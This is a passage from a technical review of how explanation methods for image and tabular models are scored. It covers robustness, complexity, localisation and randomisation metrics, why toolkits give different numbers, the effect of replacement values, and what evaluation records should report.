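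Both metrics depend on the scale of the attributions. A method that returned twice the gradient times input would score 0.6 and 6, although it is no less stable. Relative input stability avoids this by comparing proportional changes:

relative input stability = maximum of ‖(Φ(y) − Φ(x)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(y − x) / x‖ over nearby y with the same predicted class

The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature. Lower scores are better. In the example, gradient times input scores 1 because a 10% change in a feature changes its attribution by 10%, and doubling the attributions doesn't change the score. Attributions or pixels that equal zero would cause a division by zero, so software must replace them with a small number. Klein and colleagues also use two related metrics that replace the change in the input with the change in the model's output or in its internal representation.

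All these metrics are based on the idea that a small change to the input should not change the explanation much. That is doubtful if the change also affects what the model does. Bhatt and colleagues therefore compare an input only with neighbours that have the same output. The definition by Yeh and colleagues has no such condition, so a faithful explanation can get a poor score because the model's behaviour changes abruptly near the input.

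A program that returned (1, 2, 3) for every input would get a perfect score of 0 on all three robustness metrics without using the model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest lowering sensitivity only as long as infidelity does not get worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an input, often achieves this. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, it lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

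But the two properties do not always improve together. On ImageNet photographs, Yeh and colleagues tested an explanation they had designed to minimise infidelity. It had the lowest infidelity of those they tested (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so choosing by robustness alone would have ruled it out.

### Complexity

Complexity metrics measure how concentrated an attribution is, on the assumption that people find an explanation with fewer features easier to understand. Bhatt and colleagues divide the absolute value of each attribution by the total, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

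complexity = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A lower score is better. The score is 0 when one feature's share is 1 and reaches its maximum, ln D for D features, when all shares are equal. A's shares are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, and B has the same shares in reverse order, so both score 1.01 out of a possible 1.10. The metric cannot distinguish them because it does not depend on which feature has which share.

Sparseness uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The calculation sorts the absolute attributions from smallest to largest, calls them e₁ to e_D, and computes:

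sparseness = sum of (2i − D − 1)eᵢ / (D × sum of eᵢ)

A higher score is better, unlike with entropy. A's score is (−2 × 2 + 0 × 4 + 2 × 6) / (3 × 12) = 0.22, and B's is the same. Equal attributions score 0. The appendix of *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* also gives a version with an extra division by D − 1, which would halve these scores. The extra division does not affect a ranking on images of one size, but raw scores from the two versions are not comparable.

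In the three-feature model, the single-feature map (0, 0, 5) has an entropy of 0 and the highest possible sparseness, although c is the least important feature. Averaging two explanations of minimum complexity can produce one of maximum complexity. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features.

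It is also doubtful that highlighting fewer pixels makes an explanation of an image easier to understand. In Klein and colleagues' benchmark, the three complexity metrics hardly disagreed, and all of them rated Grad-CAM and similar methods as complex, even though those methods' maps looked more localised and less noisy to the researchers than others. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch of 100 equally bright pixels scores the same as 100 such pixels scattered over the image. Klein and colleagues suspect that this matters less for the small images that the metrics' inventors first used.

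### Localisation

Localisation metrics score a heatmap against a marked region, or mask. The pointing game looks only at the highest attribution:

pointing game = 1 if the feature with the highest attribution lies inside the mask, 0 otherwise

Averaging over many images gives the share of hits. Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map:

relevance mass = sum of φᵢ inside the mask / sum of all φᵢ

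Higher scores are better for both metrics. Relevance mass needs non-negative attributions. With the attributions 4, 1 and −2 and a mask around the first feature, it would be 4/3, but a share can't exceed 1. The size of the mask also matters, because a uniform map scores the share of the image that the mask covers. In the experiments by Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, the boxes around handwritten digits and pictures of clothing covered about 35% of the image on average and up to 64%. A relevance mass of 0.6 would be impressive for a small box, but for the largest box it would be slightly worse than the score of a uniform map.

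These metrics can rank a backward explanation above an accurate one when a network recognises dogs by the lawn. In the three-feature model, let a and b be parts of the lawn and c the dog. The model gets five of its six points from the lawn, but the mask marks only the dog. The accurate attribution (3, 2, 1) and A both miss in the pointing game and have a relevance mass of 0.17. B, the backward explanation, scores a hit and a relevance mass of 0.5 because it puts the most weight on the dog, which contributes only one of the six points. *RISE* justifies its deletion and insertion tests by arguing that regions drawn by people cannot show what caused a model's decision.

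### Randomisation

The model parameter randomisation test turns the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues into a number. It computes an explanation for the trained model f and another for a copy fᵥ with random weights in layer v, and then measures how similar they are. The version in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* averages over all V layers:

randomisation score = (1/V) × sum over v of corr( Φ(x; f), Φ(x; fᵥ) )

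This version uses rank correlation, and lower scores are better. If randomizing the weights changes the model from 3a + 2b + c to a + 3b + 2c, the gradient changes from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 3, 2), and the rank correlation is −0.5. A method that always returned B would score 1, the worst possible score, as would an edge detector.

A metric's score can depend heavily on whether the software keeps the signs of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and compared the gradient maps from before and after. The rank correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without them. Lower is better in this test, so a user who drops the signs because the heatmap does not show them gets a much worse score for the same maps.

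A program that returned fresh random numbers every time would do well on this test, because the correlation would average about 0, close to the score that people hope for from a good explanation. A low correlation shows that the map changed, but not that it was right about the trained model. Researchers also disagree about how much it proves when a method fails the test.

A related metric, random logit, leaves the model unchanged and compares the explanation for the predicted class with one for another class. Lower similarity is better here too. The metric can detect a method that highlights the same object whatever class the user asks about, but an explanation made of random numbers would again pass.

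### Axioms

Completeness is the rule that the attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline x₀ to the input x:

sum of φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

The score can be the size of the gap, where 0 is best. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions should add up to 6. A's add up to 12, so its gap is 6, and B has no gap. Yeh and colleagues show that completeness is a special case of infidelity, in which the only perturbation moves every feature to the baseline at once. With that perturbation, A's infidelity is 36 and B's is 0.

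An attribution can easily satisfy completeness without explaining anything. The attributions (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 6) both pass, and any attribution with a non-zero total can be rescaled to pass. Sarpong and Commey list further axioms that rule out some of these cases. Sensitivity, for instance, requires a non-zero attribution for every feature that changes the prediction, which excludes (0, 0, 6). B still passes, even though it puts the features in reverse order.

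Sarpong and Commey value axioms mainly as theorems about a method, because a proof covers every model and input. A completeness score from a toolkit covers only the cases that the user ran, but it can still reveal numerical errors, such as those from running Integrated Gradients with too few steps. For the model 1 − e^(−5x) from the first section, the attribution should be 0.993 when x goes from 0 to 1. Two steps, with the slope taken at the middle of each, give 0.775, and twenty give 0.991. A user who sees the larger gap knows to add steps.

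## Why the same metric gives different numbers

The infidelity formula does not specify which perturbations to use or how many, so anyone who implements it has to decide. Le and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter by scoring the same three explanations with four programs. They chose infidelity because more toolkits included it than any other metric.

### One digit, four programs

The test used a single handwritten digit from MNIST and the network from Yeh and colleagues' paper introducing infidelity. The explanations came from saliency (the plain gradient), Integrated Gradients and its relative GradientShap, which averages slopes between the image and randomly chosen reference images. Le and colleagues scored them with Yeh and colleagues' own code and with three toolkits: Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL, which works with the PaddlePaddle framework, keeping the default settings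 throughout.

| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency divided by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

Lower scores are better. All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but their scores differ widely. If one paper reported 10.02 for saliency and another reported 24,780 for Integrated Gradients, a reader would think saliency was far better, although every program ranked it last.

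The gaps between methods also differ between toolkits. In Quantus, GradientShap is 3% worse than Integrated Gradients, and saliency is far worse than both. In Captum, GradientShap is 24% worse than Integrated Gradients and almost as bad as saliency. Someone who used only Captum might decide that GradientShap was hardly worth its extra computing time. Le and colleagues still consider comparisons within one toolkit useful, but they call comparisons between publications meaningless unless the reader knows the toolkit and its settings.

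The matching order is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from one image and one network. Two of the three methods are also closely related, so the programs' results match mainly in ranking saliency worst. Saliency may also be at a disadvantage because it gives slopes, while the other two methods' attributions usually include the input, and the two kinds need different versions of the infidelity formula. A test on many images, with several attributions of each kind, could show whether the order stays the same across programs.

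### What the programs do differently

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the default perturbations, which do differ a lot. According to its current documentation, Quantus blackens squares 4 pixels wide and averages over ten perturbations. InterpretDL's code slides grey squares 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide across the image in steps of 8 pixels, but by default it first enlarges small images to 224 pixels. On a 28-pixel MNIST image, the squares would therefore cover areas 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide, the largest being more than half the width of the image.

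Captum has no default perturbation. Its *Metrics* documentation page lists the perturbation function as something the user must supply, and the example there adds very slight random noise to every pixel. If version 0.5.0, which the experiment used, worked the same way, somebody had to write or copy a perturbation function, so "default settings" does not fully describe the Captum test. Slight noise and black squares both give scores that can legitimately be called infidelity. However, such small changes favour the plain gradient, as the previous section showed, and black squares do not necessarily do so.

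Newer packages add more variants. BEExAI perturbs inputs with noise whose size the user can set, while attribench takes a collection of perturbations and returns a separate infidelity score for each.

The programs also differ in a step that the published formula leaves out. Before comparing an attribution's predicted changes in output with the real ones, InterpretDL multiplies all the predictions by whatever number makes them fit best:

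β = average of (predicted change × real change) / average of (predicted change)²

According to a comment in Captum's code, this step is missing from Yeh and colleagues' paper but present in their official program. A programmer who worked only from the paper would therefore fail to reproduce the original scores. Captum makes the step optional and leaves it off by default. Quantus's documentation lists no such option for the metric.

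Like the other kinds of rescaling in the previous section, this step can reverse a ranking. For the model 3a + 2b + c, attribution A, (6, 4, 2), had an infidelity of 4.67, and the backward attribution B, (1, 2, 3), had a better score of 2.67. The best multiplier for A is ½, which makes its predictions match the real drops of 3, 2 and 1 and lowers its infidelity to 0. The best multiplier for B is 5/7, which lowers its infidelity only to 2.29, so A now has the better score.

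Rescaling also limits how high the score can go. The multiplier can be 0, so no explanation can do worse than one that gives every feature zero importance. Without rescaling, the score has no upper limit, and an attribution with very large values can have an enormous infidelity. This fits the table, where the two programs that rescale gave scores below 14 and the two that normally don't gave scores in the thousands or millions. This difference is probably a cause of the discrepancies, along with the perturbations. The inference is based on the current code, and the versions used in the experiment may have worked differently.

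In this case anyone could check the original code, but programmers can have even less information to work from. According to Quantus' *User guidelines*, the inventors of a metric often don't publish their code, and some papers omit the mathematical definition or the settings.

### Removing a feature means replacing it

An image network usually needs a number for every pixel, so a metric that removes pixels must put other values in their place. Even with identical code, two users can get different scores if they choose different replacement values.

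Suppose a network's confidence that a photograph shows a husky falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when black squares cover the dog's head. The network may have recognised the dog by its head. But its training data probably contained no photographs with black squares, so its confidence might have fallen wherever the squares were placed. An altered photograph like this, which is unlike the training data, is called an out-of-distribution input. The metric counts the whole drop of 0.6 in the explanation's favour, and the score doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the evidence in the head and how much from the unfamiliar squares.

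Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. Hase and colleagues later added that a network's behaviour on such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights. The same heatmap could therefore score differently on two networks trained on the same photographs, for reasons unrelated to the heatmap.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how the replacement value affects the ranking of explanation methods. ("Baseline" in their title means the replacement value.) They computed deletion and insertion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used eleven replacement values:

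- four single colours: black, the average and the median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the image itself
- a randomly chosen colour
- two kinds of random noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- two ways of scrambling the frequencies that make up the image.

The deletion ranking changed markedly with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that made a preferred method rank higher. The same happened with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that processes a picture in patches.

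A model with two features shows why. Its output is 3a + b, which equals 8 when a = 1 and b = 5. The plain gradient is (3, 1) and ranks a first. Gradient times input is (3, 5) and ranks b first. If the metric replaces each removed feature with 0, removing b lowers the output by 5 and removing a lowers it by 3. Gradient times input then has the better (lower) deletion area, 7 against 9. If the metric instead subtracts random noise between 0 and 1 from each removed feature, the output falls by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, whatever their original values. The plain gradient then has the better area, 13.5 against 14.5.

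Picard and colleagues give a general proof for linear models, in which every feature has a fixed weight. When the replacement value is 0, the methods with the best deletion scores are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output. When the metric uses noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The proof as written adds positive noise, which raises the output when the weights are positive, so this result holds only if the noise is subtracted, as in the example above. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best order depends only on the weights, while with 0 it depends on the weights times the inputs. The two versions of the metric can therefore rank the methods differently even when the model is simple and none of the methods contains a mistake.

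Insertion gave a much more stable ranking on the ResNet-50, but the rankings may agree because all the tests share a flaw. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by computing the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to normal photographs. Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the replacement value, so it rewards methods that need only a few steps to produce an image similar to the training data.

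Blücher and colleagues had proposed another way to get a stable ranking, by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten replacement values and twelve methods, and the ranking was still unstable. They suggest that the ranking looked stable in the earlier tests because those tests included only replacement values that remove little information.

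### Attempts to repair the test

A good replacement value would remove the information in a region and still leave an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual choices, the values that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. The network also didn't treat all of these values as empty. It confidently assigned several images to a class even though they contained nothing but the replacement value.

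Image generators can fill a gap with something realistic, but they may restore the evidence that the metric deleted. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good explanation marks the snow, the metric deletes it, and the generator paints new snow to match the rest of the picture. The network's confidence stays high, so the correct explanation scores badly. In another of Picard and colleagues' examples, one explanation marked random pixels and another marked a structured region. The generator reconstructed much the same picture in both cases, which would give the two explanations the same deletion score.

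Their solution is to compute a replacement image for each network. The program searches for an image that makes the values entering the network's last layer zero, so that the image contains no evidence for any class. This gave a better trade-off than the usual choices. However, the search may not find the best image, and because every network needs its own, the test differs slightly between networks and their scores are harder to compare.

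Other researchers change the network or fill the gap differently. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new network was trained on images with such gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR takes more computing time because comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires 20 new networks, or 100 if researchers repeat each training five times to average out chance.

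ROAR also doesn't measure what most users want to know, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one the explanations describe. Suppose a bank's data contain two columns that always match, and its model uses only the first. A faithful explanation marks the first column. When that column is removed, the retrained model learns from the second, so accuracy does not fall and the faithful explanation looks worthless. The shape of the gaps can also distort the result. If an explanation method marks the outline of the animal, the gaps in cat pictures are cat-shaped, and a retrained network can recognise the cat from the gap.

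ROAD, or "remove and debias", is meant to hide the gaps so that the original network can be tested without retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. This takes much less computation than ROAR. But the neighbours carry some of the information that the metric is supposed to remove, which is why Picard and colleagues want replacement values that do not depend on the image. The method also needs features that resemble their neighbours, as pixels in a sky do. An applicant's income has no such relation to the next column in a table.

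F-Fidelity is a compromise between the two. It trains a copy of the original network a little longer on images with random parts missing, so that the copy can better handle the gaps made during the test. These training gaps do not depend on any explanation, so their shape does not reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method in the comparison. During the test, the metric removes only a limited, random share of the features that an explanation ranks highest, which keeps the damage similar to that in the copy's training images. F-Fidelity requires far less training than ROAR, but it still needs access to the training data and the network's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. The extra training may also have changed what the copy relies on.

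| Approach | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement image for each network | The replacement value | A new search for every network, and a different test for each |
| ROAR | The network, by training it again from the start | Many training runs, and scores that describe new networks |
| ROAD | The way of filling gaps | Some information remains, and features need neighbours |
| F-Fidelity | The network, by further training | Access to data and weights, and scores that describe a copy |

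Someone who wants to know what a particular deployed model relied on has good reason to test the original network, even with imperfect replacement values. ROAR suits a researcher who wants to know which pixels contain useful information about the class. The approaches measure different things, so their rankings can disagree without any of them being wrong. Toolkit users may also have little choice of method. In the inventory by Le and colleagues, Quantus included ROAD and XAI-Bench included ROAR.

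### Annotations and thresholds

Localisation metrics need no replacement value because they do not alter the input, but they depend on other choices. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) varied these choices systematically, using four datasets: drawings of simple shapes, three-dimensional versions of them, brain scans and CT scans of lungs. The study derived four annotations from each marked region: the region itself, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. It then scored Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines Grad-CAM with a detailed gradient map), Integrated Gradients and saliency.

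They computed each metric in a soft and a hard form. The soft form uses the attribution values unchanged, while the hard form keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, here the top 10%, and weights them equally. The two forms can rank heatmaps differently. For example, one heatmap has a pixel with a value of 8 inside the marked region and a pixel with a value of 2 outside it. Another has two pixels with a value of 3 inside and two with a value of 2 outside. The soft form measures the share of the total value that lies inside the region, so the first heatmap scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. If the hard form keeps the top two pixels, the second heatmap scores higher, because both of its top pixels are inside the region and only one of the first heatmap's is.

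Karagoz and colleagues found reversals like this in real scans. They put four metrics on a common scale, where 0 is the average of the four methods and higher is better, and then averaged the metrics. The results below are for the region annotation on brain scans and the boundary annotation on three-dimensional shapes.

| Method | Brain scans, soft | Brain scans, hard | 3D shapes, soft | 3D shapes, hard |
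|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | **1.21** | −0.29 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | **1.23** | 0.29 | −0.52 | **0.89** |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.83 | −0.86 | **1.40** | −0.80 |
| Saliency | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.59 | −0.32 |

On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM ranks first in the soft form and Grad-CAM ranks first in the hard form, whichever of the four annotations is used. This is probably because Grad-CAM's blobs have a wide, faint fringe outside the marked region, which the soft form counts and the hard form cuts off. On the three-dimensional shapes, Integrated Gradients falls from first place in the soft form to last in the hard form.

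The annotation also matters when the form stays the same. In the soft scores for flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scores 0.88 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.02 when the annotation is the region, but 0.75 and 0.93 when it is the boundary. The shapes and heatmaps are the same in both cases. A laboratory that draws boxes instead of outlines to save money may therefore recommend a different method.

For each explanation method, Karagoz and colleagues also ranked the four annotations by how well the method scored on them, once with soft metrics and once with hard ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.67 for the flat shapes, equivalent to swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four. It was 0.42 for the brain scans and the three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for the lung scans. The lung result is the least certain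 because only 50 of the test scans had annotations, and several lung scores varied widely when the team repeatedly resampled the scans.

The top 10% is a choice of threshold, so the researchers tried ten thresholds between 1% and 100%. Pointing game scores hardly changed, since they depend only on the highest attribution. Measures of overlap were moderately sensitive. The Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive. It measures how far the most distant point in either shape is from the other shape, so one stray pixel above the threshold can determine the result. Results for real scans and three-dimensional data depended more on the threshold than results for the simple drawings did. A method that looks stable on drawn shapes may therefore need to be checked again before anyone relies on its scores for medical images.

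### What a shared implementation settles

If two groups run the same release of the same toolkit with the same settings, many of these differences disappear. Both groups rescale the attributions or neither does, and both use the same squares. Their results can still differ because the perturbations are random, but they can reduce this variation by drawing more perturbations.

The software release can affect a score because even a shared program can contain errors. According to Ecosyste.ms, Quantus 0.3.2 corrected a metric called IROF, which removes an image's segments one after another. Earlier releases accumulated the removals and counted the segments incorrectly. IROF scores from releases 0.3.1 and 0.3.2 therefore come from different calculations, although the toolkit and metric names are the same. Release 0.2.2 had already fixed a fault in a function that several metrics can use to write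 replacement values into an image.

Shared code does not make the defaults right. If every laboratory uses black as the replacement value because the toolkit does, their scores will agree but share any bias that black introduces. For a linear model in which black has the value 0, gradient times input would rank first in every laboratory, and each new paper would seem to confirm the last. With a different default, another method would have ranked first just as consistently.

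Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the inventors of metrics usually had image classification in mind and that settings may need to change with the data. But when a laboratory adapts its settings to its own data, its scores become less comparable with those of other laboratories. Keeping a common default as one of several settings would avoid this. Other groups could compare the default score, and the remaining scores would show whether the result depends on the default setting.

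Because attribench scores every explanation under each perturbation in a set, users can easily check whether a ranking holds across replacement values. The evidence is stronger for a method that leads under black, noise and blur than for one that leads only under black. But the insertion results show that a ranking can be stable across many replacement values even when all of them produce images that the network cannot process normally.

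## What has to be reported with a score

Even with a common toolkit, a reader learns little from the final score alone. If a leaderboard lists only an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, nobody can rerun the test or tell whether 0.74 is good.

### What a record needs

Readers need the toolkit's name and release to rerun the test, because a correction between releases can change the calculation. Language model evaluation has the same problem. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation programs.

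The metric's settings are just as necessary, because the replacement value, the treatment of signs and the rescaling can each reverse a ranking. Authors should also state whether a high score is good. A lower deletion area is better, but *Image Attribution on CelebA*, a copy of a results table from the website Papers with Code, labels it "higher is better" and so ranks the worst-scoring method, Grad-CAM (0.2865), first, ahead of LIME (0.1484).

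Another setting is the model output the metric tracks. When a two-class model's raw score falls 25%, from 8 to 6, the corresponding probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%.

The name ResNet-50 describes only an architecture, so the record also needs the trained weights. Quantus' guidelines give the example of a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features and may switch to the other after retraining. A faithful explanation would then highlight a different feature, and a reader who didn't know the weights had changed might think the explanation method was unstable.

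The record should list the individual images or rows used, because the dataset's name and the recipe for sampling it may not be enough to identify them. Batzner and colleagues used the original recipe to rerun a record-matching test from HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks, but the order of the rows had changed. Their run had no examples in common with the official one, so they couldn't compare the scores.

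The explanation method's settings have to be reported too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign that Integrated Gradients gave to most features. Sarpong and Commey also want papers to state what counts as a feature, since scores for single pixels are not comparable with scores for larger patches.

Many explanation methods and metrics use random numbers, and a seed fixes which ones a program draws. Without the seeds, someone who reruns an evaluation and gets a slightly different score can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or to a mistake. A single seed makes the run repeatable but doesn't show how much the score varies by chance, so authors should report results for several seeds.

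Scores for each input allow fairer comparisons than averages do. Suppose method A scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on four images, and method B scores 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The averages, 0.575 and 0.625, look close because each method's scores vary so widely. The individual scores show that B scored 0.05 higher on every image.

Finally, Quantus' guidelines recommend scoring a random explanation as a control. A score of 0.74 on the insertion test is unimpressive if random attributions get 0.70, but good if they get 0.30. A control can also expose a mistake in published results. Wizwand's *SOTA Attribution Performance Evaluation benchmarks and papers with code*, a page of results collected from papers, lists "Random" as the best method on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a "Positive AUC" of 0.635. If this is the area under the curve when the most important pixels are removed first, as the name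 suggests, the site has ranked the scores backwards.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Papers often leave such details out. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of explanation metrics from 2021 to 2025 and identified five recurring failures:

- Authors introduce metrics without declaring which property they are meant to measure.
- They report results without the conditions under which those results hold.
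- Few of them test how sensitive or stable a new metric is.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- They are inconsistent about providing code, and many metrics exist only as definitions.

Their remedy is the XAI Evaluation Card, a short form that authors would attach to any paper that introduces a metric. It is modelled on model cards, the standard summaries developers publish of a model's performance and intended use. The card has four parts. Under identity, authors name the metric, the property it measures and its place among Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. Under scope, they describe the models and data it suits and list its assumptions. The validation part covers code, tests of the metric, known failures and "gaming risk", the ways a method could score well without improving on the property being measured. In the last part, authors compare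 the metric with related ones and state which should take priority if they conflict.

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill out a card for the deletion metric. Under gaming risk, they write that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, which lowers the model's confidence for the wrong reason. Under known failures, they write that a model may fall back on a correlated feature still in the image. If deletion and insertion disagree, they would prioritize deletion when the user must know which features the model needs, as in a safety audit. They advise against using deletion alone.

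The form also has no field for whether a high or low score is better, and the example is inconsistent on this point. It describes gaming as a way to get a "high" deletion score and warns that correlated features can make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation". Both statements make sense only if a high score is good. But the card defines the metric as the area under the deletion curve and links to the code for RISE, where low is good. A field for the score's direction might have exposed the inconsistency.

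The card describes a metric in general, so a reader with a perfect card for insertion could still not know which starting image produced the 0.74. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card does not settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

It also depends on adoption. They suggest adding it to the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use, starting with workshops, and having a language model draft the factual fields. Authors would still write the fields that need judgement, including gaming risk. Authors have a reason to write little about gaming risk, because describing it exposes a weakness in their own metric, so reviewers would need to check that field closely.

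### A checklist for attributions

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey applies to any study that uses an additive attribution, one whose numbers split the prediction among the features. It has ten items in three blocks. The first block covers the model, the output being explained, the features and the baseline. The second covers how the method represents a missing feature, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its sample sizes, seeds and approximation error. The third covers evidence and requires a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and the known failures that could apply.

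In one of the checklist's worked examples, Sarpong and Commey report an insertion score of 0.74 and describe the explanation much more fully than the metric. They specify the blur of the baseline, the 200 integration steps and an integration error below 1%, but not the starting image for the insertion test, the number of test images, the toolkit release or the score for a random explanation. A study could therefore complete both the checklist and the XAI Evaluation Card and still leave out the metric settings it used.

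The other example explains a credit model using 1,000 reference records from the training data. It reports no sampling error because the program calculates the Shapley values exactly. The values are exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would probably give slightly different attributions. To repeat the result, someone would need the list of records or the seed used to select them.

### A shared store for results

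Completed forms are more useful when people can search and compare them. Every Eval Ever, described by Batzner and colleagues, is a shared format and public store for AI evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, including their range and whether higher or lower is better. Contributors can add a file with the model's individual outputs. Unknown settings stay blank, and when two sources disagree, the store keeps both results. By 4 May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

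The store probably contains no explanation results. Batzner and colleagues mention none, and the project's own converters read logs from three programs for testing language models. But the store covers so many benchmarks that a few explanation scores could have gone unnoticed.

The format organises results by model, but an explanation score describes a model and an explanation method together. A contributor would have to list the method, its baseline and the replacement value in the place for additional details, where other people's software might not look for them.

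Evaluation Cards, a separate project despite its similar name, takes results from this store and marks what each one lacks. For an ordinary test, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires the record to include only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. Even so, 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one required setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, the developers had reported 0% of the basic settings and the outside evaluators 16.6%.

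The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, later reported that 78% of results had at least one undisclosed item. The list of items has changed since the paper, so this does not necessarily mean that reporting has improved.

These figures concern language models, but they suggest that providing a field for a setting doesn't get people to fill it in. Evaluation software already has most of the settings when it runs a test, so it could write them to the record automatically, as XAIB partly does.

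### Who calculates the score

Organisers of a central record can collect finished scores, run submitted code themselves, or publish the raw explanations for others to score.

| What the record collects | Errors others can find | Errors that may remain | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from authors | Impossible or duplicated numbers | Wrong settings, data or direction | Submitting only good results |
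| Code that a server runs | Misreported scores, differences in version or data | Faults in the server's own metric | Tuning a method through repeated submissions |
| Raw explanations | Faults in scoring and averaging | Faults in how the authors produced the explanations | Releasing only favourable examples |

Collecting scores from developers is the least work for the organisers. On the OpenXAI leaderboard, developers run the tests themselves and submit their scores and a link to their code through a form. Others can check the code, but they might not. Some of the leaderboard's figures need checking. Gradient times input has the same eight scores, to three decimal places, on two different datasets, so somebody probably copied a row into the wrong table. In another row, 81.4% of the top features match the correct explanation in both rank and sign, but only 81.0% match in rank, which is impossible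 for the same set of explanations because any feature that matches in both also matches in rank.

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face asks for even less. A score there needs only a dataset, a task and a value, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the platform does mark whether someone has independently verified a result.

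When a server runs submitted code, as EXACT does, an author can't misreport a score or choose an easier set of images, but any fault in the server's metric affects every score.

Secret test data also doesn't prevent developers from tuning a method to the metric, because they know the formula. If the leaderboard ranks methods by infidelity, computed by removing one feature at a time, a developer can submit occlusion, which has an advantage under that version of the metric. Repeated submissions make tuning easier. Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-scoring version will, on average, look about 0.019 better than it is. Organisers can reduce this effect by limiting submissions or by keeping some test data for a final ranking.

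Raw explanations, such as those released with LATEC, let other researchers correct a faulty metric or apply a new one. At four bytes per pixel, ten methods' maps for 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels take up about 2 gigabytes, which is manageable. A localisation score needs only these maps and the marked regions. Deletion also needs the model and the images, and Max-Sensitivity needs the explanation method as well.

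Batzner and colleagues compared official HELM results with their own reruns for three models on fourteen benchmarks. On one reasoning test, the official outputs of a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and low but non-zero scores. From the averages alone, the official result would have looked like very poor reasoning. With the individual outputs, a reader could see that the model had returned nothing, though not exactly why.

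Releasing everything can conflict with keeping a test fair. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding details whose release would undermine an evaluation. One compromise would be to release all explanations for a public set of images and keep a second set private on the server.

### Keeping a record available

The OpenXAI leaderboard was still online in January 2026, but there is little sign that anyone updates it. *OpenXAI*, the 2022 paper that introduced the project, promised regular additions, including text and image datasets, yet the leaderboard lists neither. Every table has six rows, which suggests that no outside group has added a method. One column still reads "TBD" in every row. The tables give no error ranges. They also have no dates or software releases, so a visitor can't tell which version of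 the code produced a score.

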